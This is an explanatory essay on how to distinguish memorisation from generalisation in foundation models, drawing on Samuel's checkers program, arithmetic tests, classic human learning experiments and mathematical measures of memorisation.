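# Memorisation and conceptual generalisation in foundation models, and how to tell them apart

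## What it means to memorise and to generalise

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Language models, which answer questions and write text, are the best-known kind. When such a model gives a right answer, it may be relying on memorisation, which means that it stored information specific to particular training examples. It may instead be relying on generalisation, which means that it learned structure that also gives right answers on cases it never saw in training. Often it relies on both. The difference matters because learned structure can help the model answer new questions, whereas a stored answer is useful only for the question it fits.

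The contrast is nearly as old as machine learning. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program for the IBM 704 that learned checkers (draughts) by two separate procedures, rote learning and learning by generalisation. Under both, the program chose its moves by looking a few moves ahead, scoring the positions it could reach, and working backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the difference in pieces.

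Under rote learning, the program kept a fixed scoring formula with four terms and stored positions from earlier play on magnetic tape, each with the score that the look-ahead had given it. If the program later looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position, it used the stored score. That score already took account of three further moves, so the program was in effect searching six moves ahead. It deleted positions that had gone unused for a long time, and the tape came to hold about 53,000 positions.

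In learning by generalisation, the program adjusted the weights of the 16 terms it used to score positions, drawn from a stock of 38, as it played, rather than keeping such a list. It compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score that a later look-ahead supported, and gave more weight to the terms that would have brought the earlier score closer to the later one.

The two procedures produced programs with different strengths. Samuel reported that with rote learning, the program opened well and recognised most won and lost endings but played the middle game poorly, and he estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many stored positions to improve much there. With generalisation, it played a good middle game but weak openings, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. He could make this comparison because each kind of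 learning had its own code and storage, so anyone could remove the tape and test how well the program played without it. The separation was imperfect, though, because the scoring formula produced the stored scores, and Samuel recognised that in a combined program they would go out of date whenever the formula's weights changed.

He also mentioned training a randomly connected net through reward and punishment, the approach from which foundation models descend, but set it aside as much less efficient.

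### Why a network has no tape to remove

A neural network computes with parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have billions of them. Text enters the model as tokens, short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a group of digits. In the first and longest stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts the next token, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the true next token more probable. To write an answer, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as prompts with good responses. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, describes a last stage in which ratings of the model's answers are used to adjust it further.

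None of these stages stores examples in a separate place. A sentence repeated a thousand times on the web and a grammatical pattern found in a million different sentences affect the same parameters through the same arithmetic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that everything a model knows about its training data must be stored somewhere in those parameters. Defining memorisation as "whatever the parameters store" would therefore include everything the model has learned, even rules. They roughly define memorisation as learning that involves little generalisation, and concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorisation and generalisation.

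The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes "Memorization Sinks", a 2025 proposal that activates a particular set of neurons for each training sequence, so that developers can later remove the memorised content without harming general language ability. Removing all of it would be a mistake, though. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that people want the same model to reproduce facts without error and to write entirely new sentences. Storing exceptions can even help a model keep a general rule accurate. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of a penguin, which a model can store as a special case without distorting what it has learned about birds in general.

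A correct answer is also not enough to tell how the model produced it. Hartmann and colleagues imagine a model trained on documents stating that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X. If the model correctly answers that A is at X, it may have combined the two statements, seen the answer in another document, or made a plausible guess.

### The held-out test and contamination

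For decades, the standard way to tell memorisation from generalisation was the held-out test. Researchers split their data, train the model on one part and score it on the other, where memorised answers should not help. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt writes that machine learning depends on this "one simple trick".

The trick requires researchers to know what is in the training data. Language models train on huge crawls of the web, where researchers also publish their tests, so the training data may contain test questions or close copies of them. This is called contamination. Hardt worries most about rankings, because a worse model may outrank a better one if it has had more preparation for the test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing. This evens out the preparation but doesn't show how much of any one score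 comes from recall.

Close copies are harder to filter out than exact ones. Developers usually filter training data by searching for matching strings of characters or words, which misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a semantic duplicate if it looks different from a test item but teaches everything needed to solve it. In one case, the test asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains such a function with a different name and method. The best single filter they tried removed only 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates in one set of programming problems, and far fewer in another.

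It is not obvious whether a model that benefits from such duplicates is recalling or generalising. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The detective puzzles are a weak comparison, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them before fine-tuning. Still, copying cannot explain the gain on the other half of MuSR, and a general improvement in reasoning should have raised accuracy beyond MuSR.

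### A table of sums and a rule for adding

Addition can be done by looking up memorised sums or by following a general procedure. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. The carrying procedure that children learn at school takes only a few lines to write down. It adds the digits column by column from the right, writes down the last digit of each column's sum, and carries any 1 to the next column. For 47 + 85, the right-hand column gives 12, so the procedure writes 2 and carries 1. The next column gives 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so the answer is 132. The table also gives 132, but it has no entry for 347 + 585, for which the procedure gives 932.

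If a learner has seen every sum in the table, no question from the table can show whether it stored the answers or learned to carry. If 1,000 of the sums are held back, a learner that only stored answers will fail on all of them, while one that carries will get them all right. Some learners do a mix of both. One could store only 5,050 sums and swap the two numbers when necessary, which combines a smaller table with the rule that order does not matter. Even the carrying procedure relies on a table, the 100 sums of single digits, which children learn by heart.

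A table of stored answers can score higher on a test than a general rule. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other applies Newton's formula and gets 76%, because the formula leaves out air friction. Anyone who judges by score alone will prefer the first system, although only the formula represents how distance depends on time.

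Testing a model on held-out sums from the same range as its training data also can't rule out a rule that works only within that range. The small network in *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) trained on 12,288 examples and then added unseen numbers almost perfectly, but all the numbers had the same fixed length, so the result doesn't show whether it could add longer ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the philosopher Saul Kripke's general version of this problem to language models. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that equals plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 would have given the same answers using quus. A finite list of right answers therefore can't prove that a model has learned the rule for plus.

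Taken strictly, the argument applies to people too. Kripke's answer for people was that a community keeps correcting its speakers, but Barman and colleagues note that a model given a fixed test has no such community. A practical response is to test longer numbers, since each length the model handles correctly eliminates the rules that work only for shorter numbers. In Barman and colleagues' experiments, models were close to perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues would expect the accuracy of a model with the real rule to decline gradually, through errors of memory or precision, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the rule is missing.

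The kind of errors a model makes matters as much as the number. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy when its prompt included examples, but *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists 80.4% for three digits, 25.5% for four and 9.3% for five. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its developers noted that it often failed to carry a 1, and inferred that it was attempting the computation "rather than memorizing a table". Yet *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly gave 99999999 for 12345678 + 87654321, then gave the same answer when the second number lost its final digit, although the correct sum was now 21111110. That error looks much more like recall than a missed carry.

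Models from 2025 still made mistakes on long sums when they answered without running code. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had them add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and sorted the errors. Misaligned columns and wrong carries in columns that summed to 9 or 10 accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The wrong carries looked random and independent of one another. If each of these borderline columns fails with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them is correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 1% failure rate over 20 such columns leaves 82% of answers correct. Misalignment seemed to be related to tokens, since GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three and did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. These look like errors in carrying out a rule, but an accuracy curve alone does not show whether a model has misapplied a rule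 or has none. Models might instead use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow patterns that together yield the sum. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes an unsettled dispute over whether they add this way or by something closer to carrying.

A correct algorithm can still fail on some inputs once it is inside a network. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition directly into the weights of language models. All ten official attempts scored 100% at every length from 1 to 30 digits, although the practice problems had at most 12. But the agent also reported that a run of five to eight neighbouring columns that each sum to 9 can break the carry. A test on random sums will hardly ever expose this fault, because a column of random digits sums to 9 about one time in ten, and five such columns in a row, starting from a given column, occur about once in 100,000.

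### Levels between copying and concept

Between a copied sentence and a full concept lie several levels, which differ in how much can change before the model fails.

| Level | Example | Survives | Breaks down when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | The opening page of a novel | A prompt with the passage's first words | The question comes in other words |
| Fact free of its wording | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Rephrasing, often translation | The answer needs a fact the model lacks |
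| Solution template | The usual steps for a familiar kind of puzzle | New names and numbers | The puzzle looks the same but its logic differs |
| Rule limited to a range | Addition up to a certain length | Any new case inside the range | A case falls outside it |
| Concept usable in new settings | Addition as the joining of quantities | New notation, size and subject | A slip occurs in carrying it out |

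The boundary between memorisation and generalisation is blurred, and researchers differ in how broadly they use the word "memorise". Hartmann and colleagues include ideas and algorithms among the things that models memorise, just as a person can learn a procedure by heart, but applying that procedure to a new sum is still generalisation. Exact text can also be hard to classify. Schwarzschild (2024), in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, points out that the short prompt "count from 1 to 1000" draws a long, fully predictable text from a chat model, which the model can produce by counting. Formal measures of memorisation have to deal with such cases.

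People who say that language models merely memorise usually mean one of the lower levels, but not always the same one. In copyright disputes the issue is mostly verbatim text, and *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes exact reproduction as a prominent definition in research too. The phrases "stochastic parrot" and Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG of the web" suggest that the model blends fragments of wording and fact, possibly with some loss of detail. On the "approximate retrieval" view, which Spiesberger and colleagues cite, some outputs are weighted combinations of similar training documents, and these could include solution templates. A critic who says that a model can only add numbers no longer than those in its training data is describing a limited rule, for which "memorisation" is a poor name.

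Evidence about one level is often not evidence about the others. If a search of the training data fails to find a model's answer, the model is less likely to have copied it verbatim, but it may still have followed a template. And a model that recites a page of a novel word for word may still add numbers by applying a rule.

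## What experiments on human learners found about rote and meaningful learning

Psychologists asked whether learners had memorised an answer or understood a rule long before language models existed. They couldn't remove the memorised answers to see what a learner could still do, so they mostly studied transfer, which means using what someone learned on one task to solve a different one.

Around 1900, many educators believed that studying Latin or geometry strengthened memory and reasoning in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth examined this belief in 1901 by training people on narrow tasks, such as estimating sizes, and testing them on similar ones. Little of the improvement carried over. Thorndike concluded that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. Learning to add helps with multiplication, for instance, because multiplying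 involves adding.

### Aiming at a target under water

Charles Judd thought that general principles could carry over as well. In *The Relation of Special Training to General Intelligence* (1908), he described an experiment in which boys of about eleven threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so a boy who aims at where the target appears to be will miss. One of the two groups first heard an explanation of refraction. With the target 12 inches down, the groups did about equally well, since all the boys had to learn to handle the dart. When Judd reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly. The others made large and persistent errors because the correction they had practised at 12 inches was wrong at 4.

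The study is still widely cited, although Judd published no scores and did not report how many boys took part. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment with 90 eighth-grade boys, using an air gun because darts tended to bounce off the water. From where the boys stood, the target appeared about 3 inches out of place when it was 6 inches underwater and about 1 inch out of place when it was 2 inches underwater. The table gives the average number of shots the boys in each group of 30 needed before they could hit the target consistently.

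| What the boys read first | Target 6 inches down | Target then 2 inches down |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| An explanation of refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| The same, plus a sentence on the effect of depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

These results only partly support Judd. The boys with the fullest explanation did best at both depths, but all three groups, including the boys who had read nothing, needed about three fewer shots at the second depth. Most of the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance, and the clearest was between 6.03 and 4.63. Boys in every group made remarks such as "I see the catch", so some of those who weren't given the theory had evidently worked out for themselves not to aim at what they saw.

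### Memorising a trick or working it out

The psychologist George Katona made a more direct comparison in *Organizing and Memorizing* (1940), using a card trick. The performer deals the top card onto the table, moves the next card to the bottom of the pack, deals the next, and so on, and the dealt cards come out alternately red and black. With eight cards, the pack has to start in the order red, red, black, red, red, black, black, black. Katona had some people memorise the order. He taught others to work it out by writing down the colours they wanted, leaving a gap for each card that goes to the bottom, and filling the gaps on later passes.

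Both methods work for the original trick. With six cards, however, the right order is red, black, black, black, red, red, which cannot be copied from the eight-card order. On new tricks like this, the people who had learned to derive the order did much better. Ernest Hilgard, Robert Irvine and James Whipple repeated the experiment with high-school students in 1953. Learning to derive the order took longer, and a day later the two groups remembered the original trick about equally well, but the students who had learned to derive the order did better on new tricks. Even so, many of them made mistakes when they applied the method.

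### Words that no child has heard

Katona knew which problems were new to his learners because he had taught them himself. Children learn language mostly outside the laboratory, so a researcher cannot know which words they have already heard. Jean Berko got around this in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) by inventing words. She showed children aged about four to seven a picture of a bird-like creature and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two and asked them to complete the sentence "There are two ...". About 91% said "wugs", a word they could not have been repeating from memory.

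Berko also asked the children for the plurals of a real word, "glass", and an invented one, "tass", which both need an extra syllable. About 91% of the children produced "glasses", but only 36% produced "tasses". Testing only the real word would have suggested that nearly all the children knew how to form this kind of plural, when most of them seem to have memorised "glasses" as a whole word.

The answers for another invented word, the verb "gling", are harder to interpret. When asked for its past tense, children mostly said "glinged", but many adults said "glang" or "glung". No adult had heard these forms before either, but they resemble "rang" and "swung". So an answer can be new and still depend on particular words the speaker has stored.

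### Three accounts of how people learn categories

Research on categories deals with the same problem, since people can sort new objects into kinds without being told how. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, trace three accounts of this ability and their counterparts in machine learning. On the rule account, the learner finds a definition, such as "red and square", and checks new cases against it. On the prototype account, the learner forms a summary of the typical member and compares new cases with it. On the exemplar account, the learner stores individual examples and compares each new case with all of them, much as the nearest-neighbour method does in machine learning.

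Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer gave the exemplar account a mathematical form in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). For a new case *x* and two categories, A and B, the chance that the learner chooses A is

P(A | *x*) = *S*_A(*x*) / (*S*_A(*x*) + *S*_B(*x*))

Here *S*_A(*x*) is the sum of the similarities between *x* and each stored A case, and *S*_B(*x*) is the same sum for B. The learner computes the similarity of two cases by multiplying one number per feature, which is 1 for a match and between 0 and 1 for a mismatch. The smaller the number for a mismatch, the more it lowers the similarity.

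Suppose a learner has seen four invented animals, three of species A and one of species B. Each animal may or may not have horns, stripes and a tail, and each mismatch counts as 0.2. The table compares the stored cases with a new animal that has all three features, and with one of the As that the learner has already seen.

| Stored case | Similarity to the new animal (horns, stripes, tail) | Similarity to an old animal (horns, stripes) |
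|---|---|---|
| A: horns, stripes | 0.2 | 1 |
| A: horns, tail | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| A: stripes, tail | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B: none of the three | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Chance of choosing A | 0.6 / 0.608 = 98.7% | 1.08 / 1.12 = 96.4% |

This learner has only four stored cases and a way to compare them, with no rule or summary of a typical A. Yet it correctly classifies an animal it has never seen, with slightly more confidence than one it has seen. Michael Posner and Steven Keele's *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968) found a similar effect in people. After learning to sort distorted versions of a few dot patterns, they sorted the undistorted patterns, which they had never seen, about as well as the ones they had practised on. The calculation shows that stored examples can produce this effect, so it doesn't establish that people had extracted a prototype, as it seemed to show.

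So a learner that only stores cases can still answer a new case correctly if it resembles the old ones. The exemplar account has more trouble when the most similar category is not the right answer. In 1989, Lance Rips asked people about a round object whose size fell between that of a pizza and a US quarter. They tended to judge it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza. The second judgement depends on knowing why quarters, unlike pizzas, come in only one size.

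Using a rule doesn't stop people from comparing examples, though. Scott Allen and Lee Brooks (1991) gave people a simple and fully reliable rule for sorting cartoon animals, then let them practise. When a new animal closely resembled a practised one from the other category, people were slower and made more errors, even though they knew the rule and it still gave the right answer.

### The dispute over the past tense

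From the mid-1980s, psychologists and linguists argued over whether children need a rule to learn the English past tense. Children often say "came" and "broke" correctly at first, then sometimes say "comed" and "breaked", and eventually stop making these errors. The traditional explanation was that they begin by memorising forms, then discover the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely for a while.

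In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small neural network to show that this pattern could arise without a rule. The network received features of a verb's sound and produced features of its past tense through a single layer of adjustable connections. It contained no list of verbs and no instruction to add -ed. They trained it first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. Soon after they added the new verbs, the network began to put regular endings on irregular verbs it had previously got right, but it recovered with more training.

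Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the network made these errors because the researchers had suddenly given it many more regular verbs, and that children's vocabularies show no such jump at the age when the errors begin. The network worked only from sound, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. Some of its answers for unfamiliar verbs were unlike anything a child would say, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Pinker and Prince thought that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones. In Pinker's later version of this theory, a stored irregular form blocks the rule, so a child says "breaked" when they don't recall "broke" in time.

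Later evidence on children fits this explanation fairly well. For *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), Gary Marcus and colleagues examined recordings of children's speech and found that the typical child made the error in only about 2.5% of the cases where it was possible. That looks more like an occasional lapse of memory than a stage in which a rule takes over. But a low error rate doesn't establish that the children have a rule. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a more modern network, also without a built-in rule. It learned its training verbs almost perfectly and formed regular past tenses for nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen. This answered many of Pinker and Prince's objections to networks, though it leaves open whether children learn the same way.

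A child who says "breaked" is probably not repeating an adult, so the error is good evidence against verbatim copying. It is much weaker evidence for a rule, because a learner that compares sounds could produce "breaked" by analogy with "baked" and "raked". Invented verbs that sound unlike any English verb provide a better test because learners can't rely much on similarity. Prasada and Pinker (1993) found that adults accepted regular past tenses about as readily for strange-sounding verbs as for ordinary-sounding ones, while irregular forms seemed acceptable only when the verb resembled known irregulars. However, Albright and Hayes (2003) found that adults also prefer a regular ending more strongly when the new verb resembles many known regular verbs, so even the regular past tense, the best candidate for a pure rule, seems to be sensitive to stored examples.

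### Fast storage and slow learning

Early networks could also forget old material when they learned new material, a weakness that turned out to be informative about human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums that included a 1, such as 4 + 1, and then on sums that included a 2. As it learned the second set, it rapidly forgot the first, whereas children who learn to add 2 do not forget how to add 1. The network used the same connections for both sets, so each adjustment for the new sums damaged what it had learned about the old ones.

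McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids this problem by having two learning systems, an idea now called complementary learning systems theory. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores single episodes and keeps similar ones separate. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes only a little with each experience and so picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays stored episodes, partly during sleep, which lets the neocortex learn new facts in between reminders of old ones.

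They illustrated this with a network already trained on several animals and plants, which then had to learn about the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to make errors about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the earlier examples, it learned more slowly but retained what it had learned before. On this theory, storing examples is part of how general knowledge develops, because the slow learner needs a supply of them to learn from.

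After surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he could form almost no new memories of events, yet he kept his language and most of his older knowledge. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire found in 1993 that patients with amnesia learned to sort dot patterns into categories about as well as people without amnesia, but were much worse at recognising which patterns they had seen. They concluded that the brain learns categories separately from examples.

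Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed in 1998 that a single store of examples could also explain this result, if amnesia makes the stored examples harder to tell apart. If each mismatch between the invented animals counts as 0.4 instead of 0.2, so that differences matter less, the chance of correctly placing the new animal in species A falls only from 98.7% to 94.9%. Recognition suffers much more. If an animal feels familiar in proportion to its total similarity to everything in memory, the new animal goes from feeling 54% as familiar as the old one (0.608 against 1.12) to 85% as familiar (1.264 against 1.48). Poor recognition with good sorting therefore doesn't prove that there are two systems, although the case for them also draws on brain anatomy and on the problem of forgetting in networks.

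### What makes learning meaningful

In *The Psychology of Meaningful Verbal Learning* (1963), the psychologist David Ausubel gave the most influential account of how teachers can get pupils to learn in a way that is useful later. In rote learning, he argued, a learner stores material word for word, with only arbitrary links to anything else. In meaningful learning, the learner connects the substance of the material to relevant things they already know. Ausubel treated these as the ends of a continuum. He also treated this distinction as separate from whether pupils discover an idea or hear it from a teacher. A pupil can understand a lecture, or find a solution by trial and error and remember it by rote.

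A pupil can thus learn the same sentence by rote or meaningfully, depending on what they do with it. *Inflexible Knowledge* (American Federation of Teachers, 2002), by the psychologist Daniel Willingham, describes a student who defined the equator as a menagerie lion running around the Earth. The student had stored roughly the sound of "imaginary line" without connecting it to anything they knew about the planet. Willingham distinguishes this from what he calls inflexible knowledge, which a student understands but can use only in cases close to the examples they learned from. He regards inflexible knowledge as a normal first step towards expertise.

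*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) showed that how people organise what they learn can make a large difference to how well they answer new questions. People learned an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess, but saw only neighbouring pairs, such as Lincoln and Einstein, always in the same order. They were then asked about every pair in both orders. Of the 54 people who learned the original pairs well enough to be included, some reported that they had combined the pairs into one ranking, and they answered nearly all the questions correctly. Those who relied less on a ranking did worse, especially on pairs they had to work out by combining others, though the two groups performed similarly on the pairs they had studied. Those who relied less on a ranking also took longer over most of the new questions than over the old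 ones, whereas the people with a ranking answered both at about the same speed. The grouping depends on what people reported afterwards, but the response times support it.

Memorising is still useful. Carl Hendrick's *The Most Important Memory is Still the One Inside Your Head* discusses work by Barbara Oakley, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues on why people still need to remember facts they can look up. For example, a pupil who knows the multiplication tables will notice at once that 8 × 7 = 102 is wrong, while one who depends on a calculator may not. In an experiment, Jeffrey Karpicke and Janell Blunt (2011) had students either practise recalling a science text or draw diagrams of how its ideas were connected. A week later, the students who had practised recall did better, even on questions that required inference.

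Learners also can't transfer what they never learned properly. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) discusses studies of children who learned the programming language LOGO, which educators had hoped would improve their thinking in other subjects. Many of the studies found no benefit, but researchers often had not checked how much LOGO the children knew. When they did check, in many cases it was too little to build on. Later studies that took this into account found transfer to related tasks. A failed transfer test is hard to interpret unless the researcher has also tested how well the learners know the original material.

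### Understanding a solution and failing to use it

People can know a solution well, understand it, and still not use it where it would help. The best-known evidence comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), in which Gick and Holyoak gave students a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

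Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. When the experimenters told students to use this story, 76% of one class-based sample found the ray solution in full or in part, compared with 8% of students who had read no story.

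Few people used the story when nobody told them it might help. In another experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall, and then tried the ray problem. Twelve of them read that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92%) found the solution. Only three of the 15 without the hint (20%) found it, and two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups recalled about three-quarters of the fortress story, so poor memory doesn't explain the difference. The groups were small, but later experiments gave similar results. Pedone et al. (2001) report that in this line of research, typically about 10% of people find the solution with no story and 30% with one, and a further 50% find it after a hint.

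Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) used the two stages to measure different abilities. To solve the problem before the hint, a person must notice that the story is relevant and apply it, whereas after the hint they only have to apply it. A person who succeeds only after the hint understood the story well enough to use it, which a test without a hint would not have shown.

Even people who invent a solution themselves often fail to reuse it. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students had to solve the general's problem on their own, and 22 of them thought of dividing the army. Only nine of those 22 then proposed converging rays for the second problem, although the instructions had suggested that the first might help.

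Success on a transfer test is stronger evidence than failure. Solving a new problem that shares a principle with the old ones, but little of their wording or subject, is good evidence that the learner has the principle, while repeating the old solutions is not. Failure on the new problem is weak evidence that the concept is missing, because many of Gick and Holyoak's students also failed at first but succeeded after a one-sentence hint. Someone testing a foundation model can give it a similar hint, as long as the hint points to the relevant knowledge without giving away the answer. The ray problem itself is no longer much use for such tests, because psychology textbooks have printed it with its solution for decades.

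## Mathematical definitions of memorisation

Unlike a person, a neural network can be trained from scratch twice, once with a particular example and once without it, and the results compared. Some of the most careful definitions of memorisation build on this comparison.

A simpler approach is to compare what a model writes with its training text. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) surveys the field and finds no universally accepted definition. Many of the definitions it lists count a text as memorised if the model reproduces it exactly, or closely enough. One team measured up to twice as much memorisation when it also counted near matches. None of these definitions separates recall from good prediction, because a model may produce a training sentence that it could have predicted without having seen it.

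### Training with and without an example

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the counterfactual memorisation of an example *x* as

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*x*) | trained with *x*] − E[*M*(*x*) | trained without *x*]

Here *M*(*x*) is a model's performance on *x*, measured as the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. E is the average over many models, each trained on a random part of the data.

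Suppose models get 0.90 of a document's tokens right if they trained on it and 0.85 if they did not. The score is 0.05, because the models could predict nearly as much of the document after training only on other documents. If the accuracies for a second document are 0.90 and 0.10, the score is 0.80, and almost all of the performance depends on having trained on that document. Models trained on both documents would get 0.90 on each, so testing only those models would not reveal the difference.

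Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models, each with about 112 million parameters, on each of three text collections. Every model received a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not. An announcement typed entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Articles about share options that followed a template, differing only in details such as the company and the prices, scored about 0.036.

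A low score can have more than one cause. The hardest documents, such as garbled text, also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not learn them. Copies are a bigger problem, because removing one copy of a famous speech that appears in a thousand documents leaves 999, and the score stays close to zero even if every model can recite the speech. Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that scores tended to fall as the number of copies rose. The score therefore measures what a model learned from one particular document. To test whether a model has stored a widely copied text, a researcher would have to remove all the copies at once.

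The measure also takes a lot of computing power to estimate. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models by chance, and for a single document this random variation is larger than the effect of leaving the document out. Averaging over many models solves the problem, and Zhang and colleagues reduced the computation by using the same 400 models to score every document. In their tests, the ranking of documents became fairly stable at around 96 models. But training a leading language model even once takes enormous computing power, so nobody is likely to train one 96 times to find out what it memorised. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) applied the measure to reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. Because of the computing power required, the researchers held out each example only five times, which they acknowledge could make their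 estimates very noisy.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) avoids retraining by comparing two probabilities from a single model. The first is the probability the model assigns to the end of a training text after its real beginning, and the second is the probability it assigns to the same ending after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that name is a common placeholder, in which case the name should also be fairly probable after other beginnings. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorised were common in this sense.

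Their measure agrees only roughly with counterfactual memorisation, with a correlation of 0.71 across 50 sequences in a small model. Text can also be "common" without the model having generalised. For example, a model might have stored a standard copyright notice word for word and produce it after many different beginnings.

### Memorisation measured in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues proposed a definition that needs only the finished model and a second model to compare it with. It relies on the fact that the better a model predicts a text, the further the text can be compressed. If a model gives a text the probability *p*, a suitable code can store the text in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a text with a probability of 1/8 takes about 3 bits and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes about 10.

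The calculation starts with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the source that the text came from. The description length of *x* under the reference is −log₂ *p*_ref(*x*). The next step is to find the description length when the trained model is available as well. The code can then use whichever of the two models gives the text the higher probability. Unintended memorisation is the number of bits that this saves:

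mem_U(*x*) = −log₂ *p*_ref(*x*) − (−log₂ max{*p*_model(*x*), *p*_ref(*x*)})

If a string has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ under the reference model and 2⁻¹⁰ under the trained model, its description shrinks from 60 bits to 10, so the trained model holds 50 bits about that string that general knowledge would not supply. If both models assign the same probability to the sum 47 + 85 = 132, the saving is 0 bits, even if the sum was in the training data. The saving is also 0 when the trained model assigns a string a lower probability than the reference does, because the code then uses the reference.

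Morris and colleagues count any other information the model has about the text as generalisation. They wanted a definition that would not treat arithmetic ability as memorisation. A model that correctly outputs all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ may well have calculated them, even if the answer was in the training data.

### How much a model can hold

To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2¹¹), so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. The researchers knew the distribution that generated the strings and could use it as a perfect reference. If a trained model could encode a training string in fewer bits than this reference, the saving had to come from memorisation.

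The models used the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits memorised rose to a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 of the random strings. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not go into memorising.

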